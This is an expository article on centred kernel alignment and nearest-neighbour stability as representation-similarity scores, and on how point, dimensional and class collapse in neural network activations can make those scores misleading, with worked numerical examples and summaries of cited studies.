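# Why representation-similarity scores mislead when neural network activations collapse

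## Centred kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour stability

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from those that earlier layers produced, and the last layer produces an output such as a class label or the next word of a text. A layer's activations for one input form a vector. To learn what a network has learned, researchers often compare two collections of these vectors, which may come from two layers of one network, one layer at two points in training, or two separate networks.

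A representation-similarity score measures how alike two collections of activations are with a single number. Two widely used scores are centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of the collections, and the share of nearest neighbours they have in common. Because of how they work, both can mislead when activations collapse, meaning that a layer maps different inputs to nearly the same vector or spreads them along only one direction. CKA may then be close to 1 for layers that have little of interest in common, and the neighbour score may be noise.

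### Representations and why researchers compare them

Suppose a researcher feeds *n* inputs to a network and records the activations of one layer with *p* neurons. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, or feature. This matrix is the representation, in the sense that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, adopt in their survey of the field. (Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the word for the function that turns inputs into vectors; the matrix is what that function produces on a finite set of inputs.)

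Two such matrices are awkward to compare directly, because the column for neuron 17 in one has no particular counterpart in the other, and the number of columns may differ. Each row, however, corresponds to the same input in both matrices. CKA and the neighbour score therefore compare the relations among rows, which show how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought CKA into deep learning with *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They used it to test whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, and whether layers of different architectures match up. They also compared layers within single networks. When they made an image classifier eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one.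 They confirmed this by training a simple classifier on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) computed CKA for every pair of layers in a network and displayed the result as a heatmap.

Researchers compare representations between stages of training and between models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares fine-tuned models with their base model to explain why reinforcement learning erases fewer old skills than supervised fine-tuning does. It mainly measures the change in the model's outputs, and a representation score extends the comparison to the inner layers. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. *Layers at Similar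 Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) applies a neighbour score to the layers of different language models.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) list findings that depend on CKA, including claims about wide and deep networks, how vision transformers differ from convolutional networks, and which layers are responsible for forgetting. They then show that one can raise or lower the CKA score with little change to a network's outputs.

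### Linear CKA, step by step

Let *X* and *Y* be two representations of the same *n* inputs. They may have different numbers of features.

The first step is to centre each feature by subtracting its column's mean, so that every column sums to zero. From here on, *X* and *Y* are the centred matrices.

The second step is to form the Gram matrix of each representation, the *n* × *n* table of inner products between all pairs of inputs:

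$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}.$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *K* is large and positive when inputs *i* and *j* lie far from the mean in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides of it. Both tables have the same size even when the two layers have different widths, so they can be compared.

The third step is to treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Multiply matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the lists:

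$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}.$$

The subscript *F* marks the Frobenius inner product and norm, which treat a matrix as a list of its entries. Many papers write the numerator using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* that for linear CKA the result is the same cosine. Because Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, this cosine is never negative, so CKA runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 exactly when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

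The same number has a second form that uses features instead of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues start from the identity $\langle XX^{\top}, YY^{\top}\rangle_F = \|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator is now the sum of the squared inner products between every feature of *X* and every feature of *Y*. This form takes less computation than the Gram form when there are more inputs than features, and more when there are fewer.

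A third way of writing CKA matters most for collapse. Any centred representation splits into principal components, uncorrelated patterns of variation across the inputs. Write $u_i$ for the *i*-th component of *X*, a unit vector with one entry per input, and $\lambda_i$ for its eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance the component carries. Write $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the same quantities in *Y*. Then

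$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Each squared overlap $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similarly the two components arrange the inputs. CKA is a sum of these overlaps, each weighted by the product of the two eigenvalues, so large components count for more than their share of the variance. For example, if a representation has two components that carry 80% and 20% of the variance and is compared with itself, the two terms in the numerator are proportional to 0.64 and 0.04, and the larger component supplies 94% of the score.

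### Rotation, scaling and other linear maps

Rotating or reflecting a representation replaces *X* with *XQ*, where *Q* is an orthogonal matrix. The Gram matrix does not change, since $XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so CKA does not change either. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying every activation by a nonzero constant *c* multiplies the Gram matrix by $c^2$, but CKA stays the same because it is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, which does not depend on their scale. Adding the same vector to every row of *X* also has no effect, because centring removes it.

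An arbitrary invertible linear map, such as one that stretches some features and squeezes others, alters the Gram matrix and generally changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to such maps. A reasonable objection is that if the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, including the map's inverse in those weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a similarity score should ignore such maps, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does. CCA is an older statistical method that finds the linear combinations of features in two representations that correlate best.

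Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs, a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations of the same size, because some invertible map turns any one of them into any other. Convolutional networks often have layers with more features than there are inputs in a test, and sometimes more than there are in the whole training set. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of directions matters in training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, so stretching a direction changes what a network learns from it. Networks trained from different starting weights also agree in their large principal components, and a score that ignores the scale of directions discards this agreement.

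Their experiment supports the choice. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same design but different initial random weights, then used each score to match every layer of one network to its counterpart in another. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA-based scores. On transformers, the design behind modern language models, all the scores passed the test, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most others. The case for CKA is therefore strongest for wide convolutional layers, and it always depends on the large components being the meaningful ones.

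### Neighbour stability

The second score keeps much less of the geometry. For each input *i*, find the *k* inputs closest to it in *X* and call this set $N_X(i)$. Do the same in *Y*. Neighbour stability is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$s_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Nearest-neighbour stability equals 1 when every input keeps all its neighbours and 0 when every input loses all of them. Huh and colleagues call it the mutual nearest-neighbour metric, and others call it mutual k-NN.

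Several related measures have similar names. The Jaccard version, which Klabunde and colleagues describe, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either set. An input that keeps 5 of its 10 neighbours scores 5/10 on the first version and 5/15 on the Jaccard version, so the two scores are not interchangeable, although they rise and fall together for each input. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, "mutual nearest neighbours" has another meaning: two points are mutual neighbours if each is among the nearest neighbours of the other. A third variant, cycle-kNN, tests whether at least one of an input's neighbours in *Y* has that input among its own neighbours in *X*.

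Unrelated representations still share some neighbours by luck, and the expected amount has a simple formula. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove it for independent representations without tied distances. Each neighbour set is then a random choice of *k* inputs from the other *n* − 1. Any given neighbour in *X* has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in *Y*, so the expected share is

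$$\mathbb{E}[s_k] = \frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, the stability expected by chance is 10/999, or about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues' variance formula gives a rough estimate of the scatter: if the neighbour sets of different inputs varied independently, which they note is an extra assumption, the score would typically fall within about 0.001 of that value. A stability of 0.05 would therefore be small but still well above chance.

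The neighbour score's chance level does not depend on how many features a layer has, whereas plain CKA's does and needs a debiased version to correct for it. But the neighbour score does depend on the number of neighbours *k* and the number of inputs *n*. If a researcher keeps *k* at 10 and adds inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, and the score measures agreement at a finer scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop in neighbour overlap on larger test sets to this effect, so scores from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

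Shi and colleagues also state that linear CKA depends on the distances between inputs, up to a common scale factor, while neighbour sets depend only on the order of those distances. A distortion that lengthens some distances and shortens others without changing their order can therefore lower CKA and leave every neighbour set intact.

The choice between CKA and a neighbour score can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared the scores of vision and language models with scores from shuffled pairings of the inputs. After that correction, the correlation between linear CKA and model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on shared neighbourhoods and found little evidence that they converge in global geometry. Shi and colleagues dispute the finding about global geometry. They argue that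 the drop can come from correcting a maximum over many pairs of layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, the CKA trend among language models kept its sign.

### Both scores by hand

Take four inputs and two layers with two features each.

| Input | *X* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| B | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

In *X* the inputs sit at the corners of a wide rectangle, in *Y* at the corners of a tall one. Halving the first feature of *X* and doubling the second gives *Y*, so an invertible linear map connects the two. Every column already sums to zero and needs no centring. The Gram matrices are

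$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&3&-5\\-3&5&-5&3\\3&-5&5&-3\\-5&3&-3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 3 in the first row of *K*, for instance, is the inner product of A and B: 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1). Multiplying matching entries along the first row gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, and the other rows give the same, for a total of 128. The squared entries of either matrix add up to 4 × 68 = 272. Hence

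$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{128}{\sqrt{272}\,\sqrt{272}}=\frac{128}{272}\approx 0.47.$$

The eigenvalue form explains the number. Both layers have the same two principal components, one that separates A and B from C and D, and one that separates A and C from B and D. Their eigenvalues are 16 and 4 in *X*, but 4 and 16 in *Y*, so the numerator is again 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128. CCA would return 1 because it gives the components equal weight.

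For the neighbour score, the distances from A in *X* are 2 to B, 4 to C and about 4.5 to D, so A's nearest neighbour is B. In *Y* the distances to B and C are swapped, so A's nearest neighbour is C. By symmetry, every input's nearest neighbour changes, and neighbour stability at *k* = 1 is 0, compared with 1/3 expected by chance. At *k* = 2 it is 1, compared with 2/3 expected by chance, because the two nearest inputs to A are B and C in both layers. Four inputs are far too few to draw serious conclusions, but the jump from 0 to 1 shows how much the score can depend on *k*.

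Changing the shape while keeping the order of distances lowers CKA but leaves neighbour stability at 1. If we squeeze the wide rectangle until its corners lie at (±1.1, ±1), keeping each input at its original corner, the distances from A become 2, 2.2 and about 3. Their order is unchanged, so neighbour stability with *X* is 1 at every *k*, while CKA with *X* falls to 0.90.

### Shrinking the cloud

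Multiplying every centred activation in *X* by 0.001 changes neither its CKA nor its neighbour score with *Y*. The corner at (2, 1) moves to (0.002, 0.001), and the other three corners scale the same way. Every entry of *K* shrinks by a factor of a million, so 5 becomes 0.000005. The numerator of CKA shrinks by the same factor, from 128 to 0.000128, as does the norm of *K* in the denominator, so the ratio is still 128/272. Distances from A are now 0.002, 0.004 and about 0.0045, with B still nearest, so the neighbour score is unchanged. Both scores between *X* and its shrunken copy are exactly 1.

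If the original activations had a mean of (100, 100), the shrinkage would leave the activations for all four inputs within 0.0023 of that point. The raw vectors would look like copies of one vector, but in exact arithmetic, CKA and the Euclidean neighbour sets would not change.

Many studies find neighbours by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, and Klabunde and colleagues treat this as the default. These angles depend on where the mean lies. If the wide rectangle has a mean of (1, 0), A sits at (3, 1) and B at (3, −1), and B is A's nearest neighbour by angle. If the rectangle then shrinks towards that mean by a factor of 1,000, C becomes A's nearest neighbour by angle, because the angles now depend almost entirely on the vertical offset, which A and C share. The neighbours change because the uncentred mean is now large relative to the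 spread. Centring first, or using Euclidean distance, removes the effect.

Scaling down the activations therefore preserves the relations among inputs, and both scores still recover those relations fully. Something other than shrinkage must explain why the scores mislead when activations collapse.

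## What collapse means and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several different changes in a representation. Each input's activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the representation is the cloud of these points. The cloud can shrink toward a single point, stretch along one direction, flatten into a few dimensions or split into tight clusters. A measure that detects one of these changes can miss another, so one number is rarely enough to identify a layer's state.

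### Four kinds of collapse

In point collapse, the network maps all inputs close to one vector. The spread of the activations is small compared with their distance from the origin or with the noise in them. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in a model that predicts events from a database of dated facts about people, countries and other entities. About a quarter of the entities in such databases never appear in the training data. Training cut the spread of these entities' vectors, relative to a reference set, from 1.02 to 0.0055. The entities seen in training formed a separate group, so a measure over all entities together could have missed the collapse.

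In dominant-direction collapse, nearly all the variance in the activations lies along one direction. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a text encoder that collapsed this way. On sentences outside its training set, one direction came to account for more than four-fifths of the variance.

In a milder form of collapse, the activations lose only some of their dimensions. The cloud of activations resembles a sheet of paper in a room, varying widely along the sheet but very little perpendicular to it. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, found this in an image network with 512 features, where about 80 directions had essentially no variance.

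In class collapse, also called neural collapse, inputs of the same class gather into a tight clump, and the clumps stay far apart. Image classifiers approach this state late in training but do not always fully reach it. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained the 50-layer network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The spread within classes shrank along the directions that separate the class means but grew along the others. Where the clumps become tight, very small differences determine which inputs of the same class are nearest to each other.

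These kinds can occur together. A cloud can be a needle and also be tiny compared with its distance from the origin.

### Why training can produce a constant output

Self-supervised training has no labels, so it needs another target. A common approach is to make two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently, and train the network to give both similar vectors. The network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector. Contrastive methods prevent this with a repulsive term, which pushes the vectors of different images apart.

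SimSiam, a method that Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced, has no repulsive term. An encoder turns the two copies into vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a small extra network, the predictor, turns $z_1$ into a prediction $p_1$ of $z_2$. The loss is the negative cosine between prediction and target,

$$\mathcal{D}(p_1,z_2)=-\frac{p_1}{\|p_1\|}\cdot\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|},$$

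averaged with the same term for the copies in swapped roles. Its lowest possible value is −1, and a constant output reaches it.

SimSiam avoids this outcome with a "stop-gradient". The training algorithm treats the target $z_2$ as a fixed number when computing an update, so the update moves the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. Chen and He trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without this step and changed nothing else. Without it, the loss quickly fell to −1, the outputs became constant, and a classifier trained on the frozen features scored 0.1% (chance level for 1,000 classes), compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Removing the predictor also led to collapse, because the combined update from the two swapped terms then has the same direction as it would without a stop-gradient. Since a network whose training diverges also scores at chance level, Chen and He confirmed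 the collapse by checking the spread of the outputs directly.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have the same weakness. A JEPA encodes part of an input and predicts the vector of the missing part, or encodes the current state of an environment and predicts the vector of the next state. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) and *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) both explain that an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

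Designers of these models use several remedies for collapse. I-JEPA, a model for images, computes its targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. VICReg penalises features that vary too little and pairs of features that vary together. SIGReg pushes the cloud of activations towards a round Gaussian. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) shows why a scheme like VICReg needs both penalties. A constant encoder has zero covariance between features, so only the variance penalty counts against it. When both penalties are zero, they rule out a constant output and lost dimensions on the training batch, but not on other inputs. Both can reach zero only if the batch has more inputs than features.

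Training may not find a constant solution even when one exists. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies when it does, using a linear JEPA whose weights are close to zero. Under simplifying assumptions, the encoder's weights split into independent patterns. The prediction target makes a pattern grow at a rate $\gamma$, and the predictor's own weights make it shrink at a rate $\sigma$. The pattern grows if $\mu=\gamma/\sigma$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Multiplying the predictor's initial weights by $\alpha$ multiplies $\gamma$ by $\alpha$ but $\sigma$ by $\alpha^2$, so a predictor that starts with large weights favours collapse. Over hundreds of training runs on each of three tabular datasets, the predicted number of growing patterns correlated with the number of dimensions in the final representation, at 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

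In this analysis, the moving average of the target encoder changes how fast a pattern grows or dies, but usually not whether it grows or dies. In experiments by Li and colleagues, however, BYOL, which resembles SimSiam but adds a moving average, kept its dimensions in a small network where SimSiam lost them, and they credited the moving average. The linear theory holds only near the zero solution, so it does not settle whether the moving average prevents this loss in deep networks.

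### Spread and cosine

The most direct measure of point collapse is the total spread. Write $x_i$ for the activation vector of input *i* and $\bar{x}$ for the mean vector. Then

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2 .$$

*T* depends on the units of the activations, so it needs something to compare with. Comparing it with the mean gives $\sqrt{T}/\|\bar{x}\|$. For a comparison with the noise floor, run the network twice on the same inputs with independent noise, such as two random patterns of dropout, a technique that switches off some neurons at random. If $x_i'$ is the vector from the second run, then

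$$N=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-x_i'\|^2$$

estimates the noise in a single run. The factor of 2 is there because both runs contain noise. When $T/N$ is close to 1, noise accounts for all the spread.

Centring removes the mean, so a low ratio of spread to mean is not a problem by itself. The ratio of spread to the noise floor is more informative, but it accounts only for noise that differs between the two runs. If both runs round numbers in the same way, *N* contains no rounding error. Neither ratio measures the cloud's shape.

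Chen and He measured spread one feature at a time. They scaled each output vector to length 1, computed the standard deviation of each feature across images, and averaged over the features. The result is 0 if the output is constant and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the outputs form a round cloud centred on the origin, where *d* is the number of features. SimSiam has 2,048 features, so the value for a round cloud is about 0.022, and SimSiam's result stayed close to that.

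Li and colleagues observed that this measure misses lost dimensions, because two features can each vary widely and still carry the same information. In an extreme case, all 2,048 features could be copies of one feature that is positive for half the images and negative for the other half. After scaling, every entry would be either $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so each feature's standard deviation would be exactly the healthy value, even though the activations vary along only one dimension.

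Another common measure is the mean cosine between pairs of vectors,

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

If all vectors point the same way from the origin, $\bar{s}$ is 1. But a harmless common offset can also bring it close to 1. Adding 100 to both features of the wide rectangle from the worked example, with corners at (±2, ±1), raises every pairwise cosine above 0.999 without changing the rectangle's shape, CKA or Euclidean neighbours.

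Centring the vectors first removes the offset, but it also removes most of what the mean cosine can detect. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if they all have the same length, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(*n* − 1), whatever the shape of the cloud. For example, it is −1/3 both for the four corners of the rectangle and for four points on a line with two at each end. The value can differ when lengths are very unequal, for instance when one input is extreme.

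Squaring the cosines before averaging them preserves information about shape. On the line, every squared cosine is 1, while in a round cloud with many dimensions, most are close to 0. For centred vectors of equal length, the average squared cosine, including each vector's cosine with itself, equals 1 divided by the participation ratio.

### Measures built from eigenvalues

Three common measures of shape, including the participation ratio, start from the covariance matrix of the features. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along the principal components, and they add up to the total spread *T*. Dividing each eigenvalue by *T* gives its share of the variance, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$.

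The simplest measure is the share of the top component, $p_1$. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares,

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The participation ratio and effective rank both equal *m* when *m* directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, so both fall to 1 when one direction has all of it. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, as the denominator of CKA does, so large components dominate it. Effective rank gives small components more weight.

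Suppose the eigenvalues are 97, 1, 1 and 1. The top component's share is 97%. The sum of the eigenvalues is 100 and the sum of their squares is 9,412, so the participation ratio is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06. For the effective rank, the top component contributes −0.97 ln 0.97 ≈ 0.030 to the entropy and each of the other three contributes −0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.046. The entropy is about 0.168, so the effective rank, its exponential, is about 1.18. By either measure, the cloud has little more than one dimension.

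A second version of effective rank gives a different answer. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defined the measure for any matrix using its singular values. The singular values of a centred representation are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, here about 9.85, 1, 1 and 1. The top share is then only 77%, and the effective rank is 2.23. De Melo Costa and colleagues use singular values, while Dinh and Vo use covariance eigenvalues, so their numbers are not on the same scale. If a researcher does not centre the representation before taking singular values, the mean also counts as a direction.

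| Eigenvalues | Total spread | Top share | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.0025 four times | 0.01 | 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 100 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 97% | 1.06 | 1.18 | 2.23 |

The two versions even rank the last two clouds differently. With eigenvalues, the needle is more collapsed, at 1.18 compared with 2 for the flat sheet. With singular values, the needle rises to 2.23 while the sheet stays at 2, so the sheet is more collapsed.

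The first two rows show that all these measures ignore scale, which is their main weakness. Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a matrix by any nonzero constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. A network whose output has collapsed to a point, except for tiny rounding noise spread equally in all directions, therefore gets the highest possible effective rank. The effective rank is undefined only when the output is exactly constant, because all the eigenvalues are then zero.

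Noise also raises the measured effective dimensionality of a cloud that has real structure. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains that such measures count all variation, including measurement error, and rise as noise weakens the correlations between variables. If noise adds 100 to each eigenvalue of the needle, they become 197, 101, 101 and 101, and the participation ratio rises from 1.06 to 3.60. Del Giudice also warns against treating the number as a description of shape, since an ellipsoid with two effective dimensions can still extend in all three.

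The top share does not measure how the remaining variance is distributed, so it can miss a partial loss of dimensions. None of the three measures can tell whether a dominant direction reflects variation across all inputs or a single extreme input. After centring, the activations for *n* inputs span at most *n* − 1 directions, so a small test set limits the effective rank even of a layer that has not collapsed.

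Eigenvalues cannot identify class collapse either. A thousand tight clumps can spread over as many as 999 directions and look very healthy. Detecting this kind takes labels, which allow a researcher to split the covariance matrix into a between-class part $\Sigma_B$, the covariance of the class means, and a within-class part. Xu and Liu's index is

$$\mathrm{VCI}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B\big]}{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)},$$

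where $\Sigma_T$ is the total covariance and † marks the pseudoinverse, an inverse restricted to directions that have variance. The index is 0 when every input sits exactly on its class mean. It does not change under invertible linear maps, so unlike CKA it takes no account of how large the directions are.

### Partial collapse in SimSiam

Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that collapse comes in degrees, whereas Chen and He had described it as something that either happens or does not. On ImageNet, a classifier on SimSiam's features scored 68.1% with ResNet-50, but only 30.0% with the smaller ResNet-18 and 16.8% with ResNet-34. All three models used the stop-gradient and the predictor.

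They suspected that the small networks lacked the capacity for so much data. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps. With 1% of the data they saw no collapse. With 5%, about 80 of the 512 singular values fell to zero, and from 10% upwards the collapse was stronger. They measured its degree with the area under the curve of cumulative singular values,

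$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\sigma_j}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k},$$

which is about 0.5 when all directions are equally strong and 1 when only one is left. Like effective rank, it ignores scale.

More collapsed networks were not always less accurate. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy by labelling test images according to their nearest neighbours in the training set. This measure depends on labels and is not the same as neighbour stability. The network trained on 5% of the data had collapsed more than the one trained on 1%, yet it had the best accuracy of all. Li and colleagues suggest that its much lower SimSiam loss on validation images made up for the lost dimensions.

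A comparison of 22 small networks supports this explanation. The collapse measure alone accounted for 21% of the variation in accuracy and the loss alone for 6%, but a linear formula combining them accounted for 95%. The formula was fitted to these same 22 networks, all SimSiam models of two sizes, so it may not carry over to other methods. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a network's quality by a collapse measure alone.

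Changing the order of the data reduced the problem. Splitting ImageNet into 100 chunks and training on one chunk at a time raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5% for ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 45.0% for ResNet-34. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 55.9% for ResNet-50, which had not collapsed.

### Collapse in joint-embedding models in 2026

Recent studies usually track effective rank during training, often with the mean cosine. Dinh and Vo compared an image JEPA with a text version of the same design, using 100,000 images and 100,000 English sentences. They argue that text is harder because many words can fill a gap in a sentence. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible answers, and the encoder can lower the error further by giving those answers nearly the same vector.

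On held-out data, the image model's effective rank settled between 4.7 and 4.85. The text model's effective rank stayed near 4.66 for thousands of steps, spiked at step 9,340 and then fell to 1.57. In an encoder with 1,024 features, an effective rank of 1.57 means the top component accounts for between 83% and about 96% of the variance, depending on how the remaining variance is distributed. Five more runs on different samples of sentences also ended with an effective rank close to 1.

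The text model's mean cosine rose to almost 1. Dinh and Vo did not centre the vectors, so a common offset alone could have produced this value, but not the fall in effective rank. In a separate comparison with more training data, the model performed at chance level, scoring 50.0% on judging whether film reviews were positive and 33.3% on a three-way test of sentence meaning. BERT, a standard language model, scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

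The same text model had an effective rank between 494 and 545 on the training data. Dinh and Vo attribute this to the model fitting noise in its training batches. Measuring effective rank only on the training data would have missed the model's collapse on new sentences.

The choice of layer to measure also matters. Many self-supervised methods train through an extra network, the projection head, and discard it afterwards. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, found that methods which keep the head's output spread over many directions can leave the layer below it, which people use after training, varying in only a few. In their footnote's example, that layer has two features, one that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and one that is always 0. If the head outputs the first feature and its absolute value, the two outputs are uncorrelated and their covariance matrix has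 full rank, but the layer below varies in only one dimension.

Demirel and colleagues then added a penalty on small eigenvalues in the lower layer to six existing methods. The layer's effective rank rose in all six, the cosines between different images moved towards zero, and nearest-neighbour accuracy improved.

Low training loss does not rule out collapse. In one group of runs on tabular data, De Melo Costa and colleagues' standard model reached a loss of 0.000 with an effective rank of 4.2 and an accuracy of 28.2%. A version with a redesigned predictor, which initially passes its input through almost unchanged, had a loss of 0.457, but its effective rank was 12.5 and its accuracy was 43.3%.

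High effective rank does not guarantee good features. In De Melo Costa and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a JEPA with SIGReg and one with the redesigned predictor had nearly the same effective rank, 186 and 189, but accuracies of 29.2% and 31.7%. The plain JEPA had an effective rank of 107 and an accuracy of 25.2%. Dinh and Vo's image model, which they treat as healthy, had an effective rank below five. The two studies used different versions of effective rank, different networks, and different training, so a value that indicates collapse in one may be normal in the other.

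## Centred kernel alignment near a single point

When a layer maps all inputs close to one vector, its CKA with another layer can take any value from 0 to 1. The value depends on the small remaining differences between the layer's activations, and on how the software centres and rounds them.

### The limit of a shrinking cloud

Let *X* and *Y* now be the raw activations of two layers, before centring. Each is a mean vector plus a centred cloud:

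$$X=\mathbf{1}m^{\top}+\varepsilon A,\qquad Y=\mathbf{1}q^{\top}+\varepsilon B.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of *n* ones, so every row of $\mathbf{1}m^{\top}$ is the mean *m*. The clouds *A* and *B* have fixed shapes, and $\varepsilon$ sets their size. Point collapse is the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Centring removes *m* and *q*, and the Gram matrices become $\varepsilon^2AA^{\top}$ and $\varepsilon^2BB^{\top}$. Therefore

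$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\varepsilon^4\,\langle AA^{\top},BB^{\top}\rangle_F}{\varepsilon^4\,\|AA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BB^{\top}\|_F}=\mathrm{CKA}(A,B).$$

As with the shrunken rectangle, the scale cancels for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula becomes 0/0. The limit depends on the shapes of the clouds, so it does not suggest a natural value to use there. With one feature per layer, $A=(1,-1,0,0)$ and $B=(0,0,1,-1)$ give a CKA of 0 at every positive $\varepsilon$, while two identical clouds give 1. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) defines the score only when both centred matrices have a nonzero norm, which excludes exact collapse.

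Real activations also contain disturbances that need not shrink with the cloud, and these matter more as it gets smaller. Suppose the second representation is the first plus a centred disturbance *E*. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove that, for a small disturbance,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\;\lesssim\;\frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|\bar X^{\top}\bar X\|_F},$$

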